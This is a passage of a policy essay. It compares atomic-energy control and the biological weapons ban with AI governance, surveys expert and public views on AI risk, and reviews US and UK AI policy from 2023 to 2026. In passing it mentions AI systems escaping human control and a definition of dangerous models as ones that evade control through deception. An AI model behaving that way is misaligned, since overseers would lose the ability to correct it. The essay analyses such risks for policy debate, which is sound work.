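A government alarmed by an AI incident would face a similar choice. It could give an existing agency a large one-year grant, which would be quick and popular, but the next budget could remove it unnoticed. Or it could commit to ten years of staff, computing power and legal authority to inspect the most advanced systems. The longer commitment carries the risk that Europe took with its chip factories. AI also changes much faster than the chip trade, so tests designed this year may be useless in three years. That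 is a reason to fix the budget and powers for a long time but let the people who use the methods choose them.

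## Whether national security reasoning has produced restraint: atomic energy and biological weapons

Calling something a security threat can persuade a government to spend money, but preventing an AI catastrophe may also require governments not to build something they want. Critics who follow Sears doubt that national security reasoning leads to that kind of restraint. Two of the three cases he studied at length concern weapons. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to put atomic energy under international control, and in 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons. Officials worried about their own country's safety both times, so that worry alone cannot explain why the results differed.

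### The plan for an atomic authority

Some of the earliest arguments for sharing control of the bomb were about American security. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreement could protect the United States from the bigger bombs an arms race would produce. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

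In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy, but insisted that it answer to the Security Council on security matters. It did so because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, while most members of the General Assembly sided with the United States. The following month the American secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the controls needed "to protect this Government". The stated aim was therefore to protect the nation from the start. A board of advisers under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, did most of the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas.

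Their proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, was still radical. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the dangerous plants itself and license harmless uses to national governments. The advisers did not believe inspectors could enforce a simple ban, because a plant that makes reactor fuel looks much like one that makes fuel for bombs. If the authority alone were allowed to mine uranium, anyone else caught mining it would obviously be breaking the rules. The authority would also do advanced research, since inspectors who fell behind might not recognise a new danger.

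The plan protected American interests at every stage. In a covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) and his committee wrote that the United States would share its knowledge gradually and disclose the design of the bomb last. They estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but not necessarily when the authority began work. National security reasoning had produced a bold proposal for shared control, though it left American bombs in place for an unknown number of years.

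### How the national narratives took over

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately left them out to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, and he wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. Truman refused to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

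Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that states would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss enforcement. His proposal also kept the veto.

Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and surrender its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Both governments had ordinary military reasons for refusing. American troops were leaving Europe, and officials in Washington saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army. Soviet officials expected the American side to outvote them in any body without a veto.

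Both delegations still spoke publicly of saving the world from atomic war, but the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his government wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Neither side changed its position in six months of debate. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on the plan on 31 December. The plan could not work without Soviet cooperation, so it had effectively failed by early 1947.

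Sears counts atomic energy as a macrosecuritization failure, and the negotiations fit his theory well because a proposal to protect everyone turned into a dispute over which country would be exposed during the transition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a similar conclusion by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals will see any AI agreement the same way if it locks in one country's lead.

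### Whether a different approach could have worked

A simpler explanation for the failure is that the two governments did not trust each other and had no acceptable way to check on each other. Stalin's spies had obtained information from Los Alamos. He already had a bomb project, and the American embassy in Moscow saw no sign that he would abandon it. Lindsay concluded from his talk with Sobolev that the Soviet Union would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped producing bombs.

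Soviet leaders kept resisting Western inspectors for decades, even though several American presidents used very different language. The deadlock eased when satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling let each side observe the other's nuclear activities from a distance. Removing Baruch's penalties would not have met Gromyko's main objection, because the original report also allowed the United States to keep its bombs at first. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in that report, but they would probably have lost interest once inspectors arrived.

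*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) makes a more general argument that does not depend on framing. When a technology is new, states are unsure what it will do and some are much better placed to use it than others, so they cannot agree on strong rules. By the time agreement is easier, the technology is locked in. Both obstacles were present in 1946, when only one country had the bomb and nobody knew how decisive it would be.

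Oppenheimer accepted part of each explanation. He wrote in 1948 that Soviet refusal to cooperate was an essential part of the answer. But he also blamed the United States for relying on UN debates instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for preaching openness while it guarded its secrets. Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, had argued that secrecy would encourage the Soviet Union to build a bomb in secret. Framing and distrust are therefore hard to separate, since treating the bomb as a national secret gave the Soviet Union more reason for suspicion.

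Still, better wording in Washington probably would not have saved the plan, because Stalin apparently had no interest in it. The plan might also have failed later because uranium was more common than experts believed. In 1946 they thought it was rare enough for one organisation to control the supply, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much more that nobody could realistically have controlled every mine.

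### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War when President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. He promised to destroy the stocks and limit research to defensive work such as vaccines, without waiting for the Soviet Union to promise anything in return.

Nixon told the public that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. This was close to Sears's humanity narrative, but the government's internal review earlier that year had concentrated on whether the weapons were useful. Germs take days to make people ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army, and the wind can blow them back over the troops who released them. The United States could also deter a biological attack without them. According to his speechwriter William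 Safire, Nixon said "we'll nuke 'em" if anyone used germs against the country.

Officials also feared that biological weapons would spread. Most countries could not afford a nuclear programme, but a biological one was fairly cheap, and the American programme was showing everyone that such weapons could work. The United States had the world's strongest conventional and nuclear forces, so it had little to gain from a weapon that would help weaker countries threaten it.

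Domestic politics made the decision easier. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah, apparently after the army tested nerve gas nearby, and protesters were condemning the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon could please some of his critics by giving up biological weapons, which few generals wanted to keep.

His treatment of chemical weapons suggests that military usefulness mattered more than public disgust. In the same announcement he promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile. Nerve gas acts within minutes and is easier to aim than an epidemic, and the Soviet Union had large quantities of it. If protest or concern for humanity had decided his policy, he should have given up nerve gas too, since it had killed the sheep.

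### A ban without inspectors

Britain, which had abandoned its own biological weapons programme in the 1950s, proposed a separate treaty on these weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union insisted until 1971 on banning chemical and biological weapons together. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force three years later. E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons* quotes its central rule, which bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may keep the small amount of anthrax it needs to test a vaccine, for example, but not tonnes of it.

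The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. The United States therefore accepted in 1972 the arrangement that Baruch had rejected in 1946. It could take that risk because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons and would still have nuclear ones if another country cheated.

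The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons, and the wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Scientists who had defected described the programme to Western governments, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield calls it the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the only one whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons.

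Some defectors said they and their colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have reassured them, or at least made it harder to use American cheating as an excuse. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats but might expose the secrets of drug companies and its own defensive research.

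This record supports Belfield's doubts about Sears counting the convention as a success, because the danger in the Soviet Union grew after the ban. But the American programme did end, so neither view describes the whole case.

Nixon's reasons raise another difficulty for Sears. Sears's theory predicts that joint action fails when leaders put the nation first, yet the United States renounced biological weapons out of concern for its own security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat the case as an example of positive linkage, in which self-interest serves a common good. In their account, states dismantled their programmes for national reasons and negotiated the convention afterwards. The United States wanted to keep the weapons from its adversaries, but the result was a lower risk of biological attack for everyone.

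National security reasoning explains the American decision to give up biological weapons well, although Britain had proposed a treaty before Nixon acted. It is less certain that the overall risk fell, because the Soviet Union was building up its own program. The Biological Weapons Convention probably discouraged other countries, since none now openly claims a right to these weapons. But American self-interest could not restrain Soviet leaders, who still thought the weapons were worth having.

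### When the national interest favours restraint

The cases suggest that national security reasoning favours restraint when a weapon adds little to a country's own power, especially if it would greatly strengthen weaker enemies. The United States saw biological weapons this way in 1969, but in 1946 the atomic bomb was its main means of countering the Soviet army.

The condition also helps to explain why verification mattered so much more for atomic bombs than for biological weapons. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country gives up its atomic bombs and that undetected cheating by its rival would then do 100 units of damage. A 10 percent chance of such cheating means an expected loss of 10 units. If the country instead gives up biological weapons but keeps its nuclear ones, cheating might do only 4 units of damage, because the rival would still fear retaliation. Even a 50 percent chance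 of cheating then means an expected loss of only 2 units, so the country can sign the biological treaty with a rival it trusts much less.

Warmer relations may have mattered as well. By 1972 the superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces and were negotiating on several subjects, so they also came closer to meeting Sears's condition of a stable balance of power. Yet about six weeks after they signed the biological convention, the same two governments only limited the number of their long-range missiles, because they still depended on them. This comparison supports the condition about usefulness, though it covers only two governments in a single period.

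The Soviet programme shows that leaders' beliefs about a weapon matter more than outsiders' judgements of its value. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, so by Nixon's reasoning it did not need biological weapons, but its scientists persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could make them far more effective.

A weapon can also become more useful after a state has given it up. A Hoover Institution publication on biosecurity warns that differences in DNA might one day allow an attacker to infect one person or group and spare others. That would undermine one of Nixon's reasons for abandoning biological weapons, and the same kind of reasoning might lead a future president to a different conclusion.

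### Where advanced AI falls

Many officials expect advanced AI to greatly increase their country's power, which makes it more like the atomic bomb than anthrax. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a state's response to AI will depend on how dangerous it considers the technology, how hostile it is to its rivals and how large an advantage it expects. A president who expects superintelligence to decide the contest with China is in much the same position as Truman was. AI is also harder to give up than either kind of weapon, because businesses and hospitals use it. Nixon could close a weapons programme and keep the vaccine research, but the training that makes a model good at writing software may also make it good at breaking into computers.

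Some uses of AI are more like biological weapons. A model that helps amateurs make a dangerous virus could make a terrorist group much more powerful while adding almost nothing to the power of a state with nuclear weapons. Once someone has stolen or published the model, others can easily copy it. So the United States and China both have a selfish reason to keep such models out of circulation, even while they compete in everything else. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a partial precedent. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the bomb from spreading.

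Observers disagree most about systems that might escape control. Someone who expects developers to solve alignment will compare superintelligence to an atomic bomb, which is dangerous but which its owner can control, while someone who doubts it will compare superintelligence to a biological weapon, which can spread back to the country that released it. A leader who shared those doubts would have a national reason for restraint, because a system that its owner cannot control is not a reliable source of power. Aschenbrenner and his critics could therefore agree entirely about the national interest and still disagree about racing, because they expect different things from the technology.

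The army also knew from the beginning that biological weapons were hard to aim, whereas the danger from AI may become clear only after years of benefits. Partial progress on alignment could even weaken the self-interested case for restraint, because a system that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful.

If governments continue to see AI as a source of decisive power, they will need much stronger verification than the Biological Weapons Convention has. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Emery-Xu and co-authors have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control for emerging technologies, though they admit that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty. A more modest approach would be to check how companies and governments use the specialised chips needed to train large models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and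 Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame, provided that governments prepare. Chip owners would fear that inspectors might steal their data or sabotage their software, so researchers would need to develop inspection methods that protect secrets. Governments would also need to build a small verification system that they could expand later.

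Chips are a better target than uranium in some ways, because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. But the approach has the same weakness as the 1946 plan, which relied on uranium staying scarce. If developers learn to train dangerous models on much less hardware, inspectors will have to find them in many more places. Preparation also has to begin before governments are ready to sign an agreement. In 1946 the two sides argued for six months about whether disarmament or inspection should come first, and neither had a tested inspection method to offer.

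## How national security professionals and the public see the threat

An argument that AI threatens a country's survival changes little unless officials and voters accept it. Officials would have to act on the warning, and voters would have to tolerate the downsides of acting. Researchers questioned both groups in 2026 but seldom asked directly about these points.

### What security professionals fear

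*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners and experts, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals, and some academics and technical specialists.

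Each respondent ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Seventy-two percent put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-made biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Only 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, and the same share included security flaws in the systems. Critics of the security label would expect respondents to rank threats from an enemy above threats from the technology itself, but AI specialists rank the risks in a similar order. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts chose three main concerns from a list of 24, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent.

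The security professionals still took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of them put it at 10 percent or more. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15 to 75 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly treats the 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, but at least half of them put the chance at 33 percent or less.

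They thought a catastrophe much less likely. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1 percent. Many must therefore imagine a loss of control that kills far fewer people. Some described a slow decline in oversight, in which officials no longer know what they have handed over to machines.

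If the risk were the same every year, the typical respondent's 33 percent chance of a loss of control within ten years would mean about 15 percent in a four-year term, a real possibility under the next president. The more worried respondents' 10 percent chance of mass death on the scale of a world war before 2050 would mean less than 2 percent per term, which gives a leader little reason to act.

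Respondents split evenly, with 39 percent on each side, on whether reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level ability in every field. Several added that the government had no procedure for acting on such signs. That is a problem for the scale of warning levels that some of the same researchers proposed.

### How much risk they would accept

In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go on. Seeking a similar figure for AI, the researchers asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35 percent said less than 1 percent, 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too unsure to name a limit.

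Only 56 people gave a definite answer both to this question and to the one about how likely a catastrophe was. Of those, 34 (61 percent) put the risk at or above their own limit. They make up less than a third of the sample, although the report's foreword attributes their view to a majority of respondents. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so some of them may have been just under their limit. The other 25 clearly thought the risk was too high, and the remaining 22 of the 56 clearly thought it was acceptable.

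Even 25 is a lot of experienced people to believe their country is running an unacceptable risk, but it is too few to show what the profession as a whole believes.

### Speed against safety

On the whole, these respondents did not favour speed, although they should have if security thinking leads to racing. The largest group, 38 percent, wanted a balance between fast development and safety. Another 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed, a difference of about three people. Twelve percent would strongly prioritise safety, and only 2 percent speed.

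They were more cautious about particular kinds of AI. When offered four combinations of high or low autonomy and general or narrow purpose, only 10 percent wanted the government to prioritise systems that are both general and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are building. Almost all (96 percent) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Their views on China only partly fit either side of the debate. 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected AI to lower it. Arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons had the support of 61 percent, with 10 percent opposed. But they rated international coordination last among ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Fewer than half thought coordination with other governments would be effective, while about three-quarters thought testing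 models would be. They seem to want agreements without expecting much from them, as many Americans do with nuclear disarmament. In their written answers, some put winning first, while others would move resources into arms control even if that meant losing some capability.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the racing argument, in which security officials treat every delay as helping the enemy. It is weaker evidence about what they would do in office, because answering a question about "balance" has no consequences. An official in office may have to decide whether to hold back a particular system just after reading that a Chinese laboratory is two months behind.

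### The gap between judgement and action

The foreword is by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute. They argue that the security community's judgement of AI is already largely correct but has not been enough to move the institutions that would have to act. They call this gap between judgement and action "the finding underneath all other findings".

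When asked about the largest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent of respondents named the speed of the response, 48 percent named legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent named coordination between government and companies. Many wrote that the government had too few technical staff to test AI systems itself and had to rely on companies' claims about what the systems could do. One said of colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan."

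The survey measured opinions, not what institutions did, so Shanahan and Reiner are partly drawing on their own experience. But official policy supports them. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment, and few respondents would have ranked them that way. Some respondents have left government, and those still serving answered in confidence and may be less frank at work.

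If Shanahan and Reiner are right, persuading security professionals is only part of the task. One argument for the security label is that permanent agencies will keep working on a danger while politicians think about something else. But many of these professionals already believe in the danger, and they say the agencies still lack the staff and procedures to deal with it.

A random sample of national security professionals might also have answered quite differently. The Institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who worry about AI were probably more likely to answer. All the participants were American, 85 percent already worked on the risks and opportunities of AI, and technology policy was the most common field of expertise. The answers may also be biased because sixteen people gave theirs in interviews, where they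 may have wanted to sound responsible, and because the options always appeared in the same order.

The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. This is a reason to check which results the publicity emphasises, but less of a reason to distrust the answers, since a campaigner would be unlikely to invent an almost even split between speed and safety. The survey closed shortly before companies disclosed that summer's break-ins by AI agents, and Tkeshelashvili is sure the break-ins would have influenced the results.

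### What the intelligence agencies report

US intelligence agencies express much less concern. They must by law report each year on threats to the country, and the latest assessment, by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), came out in March. Its section on AI is about a page long and describes no catastrophe caused by AI. The agencies write that humans must keep control of the machines, and that careful engineering has to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before wide deployment. Most of the rest covers computer chips, the advantages of leading in AI, and China's aim of overtaking the United States by 2030.

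Gabbard (2026), then the director of national intelligence, was a little more explicit when she presented the assessment to the Senate. She spoke of machines that may "autonomously violate the interests of the American people", then turned to China in her next sentence.

The journalist Ken Klippenstein approves of this restraint in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026). He argues that the technologists who warn of disaster and those who dismiss the danger are each defending a business model, while the intelligence agencies sensibly treat AI as something that magnifies existing threats. He points out that the agencies mention neither extinction nor superintelligence.

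That omission means less than he thinks, because the assessment covers threats "primarily during the next year". Someone who expected AI to cause a catastrophe in 2035 could still have agreed with it. The list also partly follows the president's priorities, as when the agencies dropped climate change in 2025. A longer study that Klippenstein cites supports him better. In 2022 Congress required the government to assess catastrophic risks over the next thirty years. RAND, which wrote the resulting report, described AI mainly as adding "entropy and chaos" to existing problems, and warned that existing AI could do this without becoming superintelligent.

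The assessment is some evidence against the idea that security agencies take a longer view than politicians. It is the agencies' best-known public list of threats, and it looks one year ahead, a quarter of a presidential term. Congress had to pass a law to get the government to look thirty years ahead.

### What voters say about leading and slowing down

Americans have been willing to call AI an existential danger for some time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. Agreeing was easy, however, because it did not require respondents to give anything up.

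Americans are less united about the AI race. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June, 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Another 34 percent thought it somewhat important, and 22 percent not very or not at all. More believed that China was ahead (36 percent) than that the United States was (12 percent). In the missile-gap years, fear of having fallen behind helped politicians argue for more weapons. So far, although more Americans see China as ahead in AI, over half still consider US leadership only somewhat important or less.

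Leading in AI was important to 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, so appeals to the AI race may divide voters more than Washington's agreement on China would suggest. Age divided people even more, with leading important to 56 percent of those over 65 and 26 percent of those under 30.

Wording matters a lot in such polls. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported stronger support for staying ahead of China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, described an April poll that set this aim against safety. Most of the 2,702 registered voters polled preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. People were more willing to compete on weapons, but Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depended on other nations developing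 them first.

The most careful study of these choices is Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

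People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This effect was about four times as large as that of either other feature. The preference was particularly strong in the United States, but in China it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while international rules were popular in the other five countries. This fits Sears's theory well, because public support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most. But across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than in policing or at work, so a military subject did not by itself make people more nationalistic.

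Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs prioritized safety less strongly than everyone else. Most senior officials belong to that group. Voters may therefore be easier to persuade of the need for caution than the people who govern them, though this comparison is exploratory.

### Experiments with race, security and extinction messages

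Polls can't separate the effect of the security label from what people already believed. To do that, researchers have to give different messages to similar groups. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, did this as part of a nationally representative survey of 2,000 American adults.

All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three randomly assigned short news articles. In the nationalist article, a senior security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. A second article quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third also warned of such a war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate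 with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

According to the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing support for more military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article did not make people more eager to race, nor did the appeal to common humanity make them more eager to cooperate.

Everyone in the experiment, including the people who read no article, had just been told about an arms race, so the nationalist message may have had little left to add. The result is therefore weak evidence that national security language is harmless. Oddly, two articles about the same catastrophic war had different results. The messenger may have mattered, or the difference may be partly chance. Because the catastrophe was a war between states, the experiment did not test how people react to a warning that AI could escape control.

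Support for military investment and support for cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many people favoured both, apparently without seeing that one might hinder the other. Those who read about the dangers of an arms race were more likely to see a conflict between the two.

Later work has focused on extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Their experiments had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which they still ranked higher.

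This counts against Kayser-Bril's view that warnings of extinction make present problems seem minor, at least for ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether such warnings affect what regulators and funders choose to work on. Agencies may respond differently from readers, because it is harder to fund work on two problems than to worry about both.

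Concern also has to lead to action. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and co-authors (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They also argue, citing tests of actual messages, that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work in advocacy and communications, so they know the problem well but also have a stake in the answer. The 1980s surveys about nuclear war also support their argument.

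None of these experiments tests the central claim directly. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same AI catastrophe to some people as a threat to the nation, to others as a threat to humanity and to the rest as an ordinary risk, then ask how much they would pay to prevent it and whether they would support slowing AI development. Zhang and Dafoe came closest, but their study predates most Americans' first use of a chatbot.

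## What governments have done about AI in the name of security since 2023

Governments have called AI a security matter for long enough that we can compare their words with their actions. Their words have varied, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2019 report devoted a much larger share of its text to militarisation, and a much smaller share to regulation, than President Biden's 2023 order did.

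That contrast may reflect each institution's job, but the two researchers also consider party politics, because most of the texts about threats date from Donald Trump's first term and most of those about risks from Biden's. They had too few documents to decide between these explanations, and an order Trump signed in 2020 doesn't fit the party pattern, because it mostly treated AI as a risk to manage. The texts they studied end in 2024, just before Trump returned to office. His administration then loosened federal control of AI in the name of national security, and within a year and a half tightened it for the same stated reason.

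### Biden's order and a proposed Manhattan Project

The reporting rule in Biden's October 2023 order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. Developers had to report on training, test results and how they protected their models from theft. The order dealt with misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it also explicitly addressed loss of control, because its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception.

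Companies did not need permission to release a model, so the order added some paperwork but probably delayed nothing. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner identifies only two main kinds of requirement in the order, one for AI developers and one for cloud companies. He considers both small compared with what the Trump administration introduced in 2026. Congress gave the government's new AI Safety Institute about $10 million for 2024, roughly one ten-thousandth of annual US spending on nuclear forces.

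In November 2024, a year after Biden's order, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took the opposite approach and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence as fast as possible. AI, cloud and data centre companies would receive multiyear contracts, and their equipment orders would get the highest defence priority. The commission treated China as the threat, and its recommendation included no safeguards against losing control of AI.

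Critics of national securitization expect this kind of proposal, but Congress did not adopt it. In November 2025 Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission aims to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project to build it, which his critics feared, but so far private companies have raced without one.

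### New names for the safety institutes

In November 2023 Britain opened the first government institute for AI safety and hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there warning of possible catastrophic harm from AI. In February 2025 the British government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

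The institute continued its work on loss of control after the name change. That July it announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, with partners including Canada's institute and several companies. The security label may have protected this work by separating it from arguments about offensive chatbots.

The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He nevertheless told the centre to focus on security risks, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems. In September the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found much easier to hijack than American ones.

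Renaming the British and American institutes did not require companies to do anything. Companies still chose whether to submit their models for testing, so the change had little direct effect on the speed of AI development. The British institute kept loss of control among its main subjects, while the American one paid more attention to a rival country. The word "security" therefore did not determine what the institutes worked on, and instructions from political leaders probably mattered more.

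### Racing in 2025

In his first week back in office, Trump issued an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Vice President JD Vance then warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, according to Abiri. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which listed more than ninety measures, including faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI. In his introduction, Trump called technological dominance a national security imperative.

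The plan also called for some precautions, namely research on how to understand and control AI systems, tests of advanced models for national security risks, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures addressed both misuse and loss of control, but they mostly required work from government agencies and scientists and did not require developers to slow down.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws that conflicted with his preference for light regulation. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, had delayed an earlier draft, and the final version limited the federal legislation it called for. Some state laws covered dangers that the federal government did not. A California law signed that September requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious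 incidents, including some losses of control over a model. The state passed it through ordinary politics, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047.

Events in 2025 mostly support the critics' view that national security language favours speed. One exception came in the same month as the order on state laws, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that believed its survival depended on staying ahead would hardly have allowed this, so commercial interests apparently mattered more than either safety or the race.

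### How Mythos changed the policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. Until then, the Trump administration had dismissed most proposals for safety testing. By early May, the White House cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security.

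The race argument weakened the resulting executive order. Technology executives had been invited to the Oval Office in May to see Trump sign it, but the White House cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Lawfare reports that this was apparently because of phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. The critics' loudest objection to the draft was that it would slow American companies in the race with China. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that gave the government up to 30 days' access to a model instead of the draft's 90.

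Few other cases show so directly that fear of a rival reduced a precaution, although that fear may not explain all sixty lost days. Some opponents also worried that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, an objection that does not depend on competition from China.

### The June order

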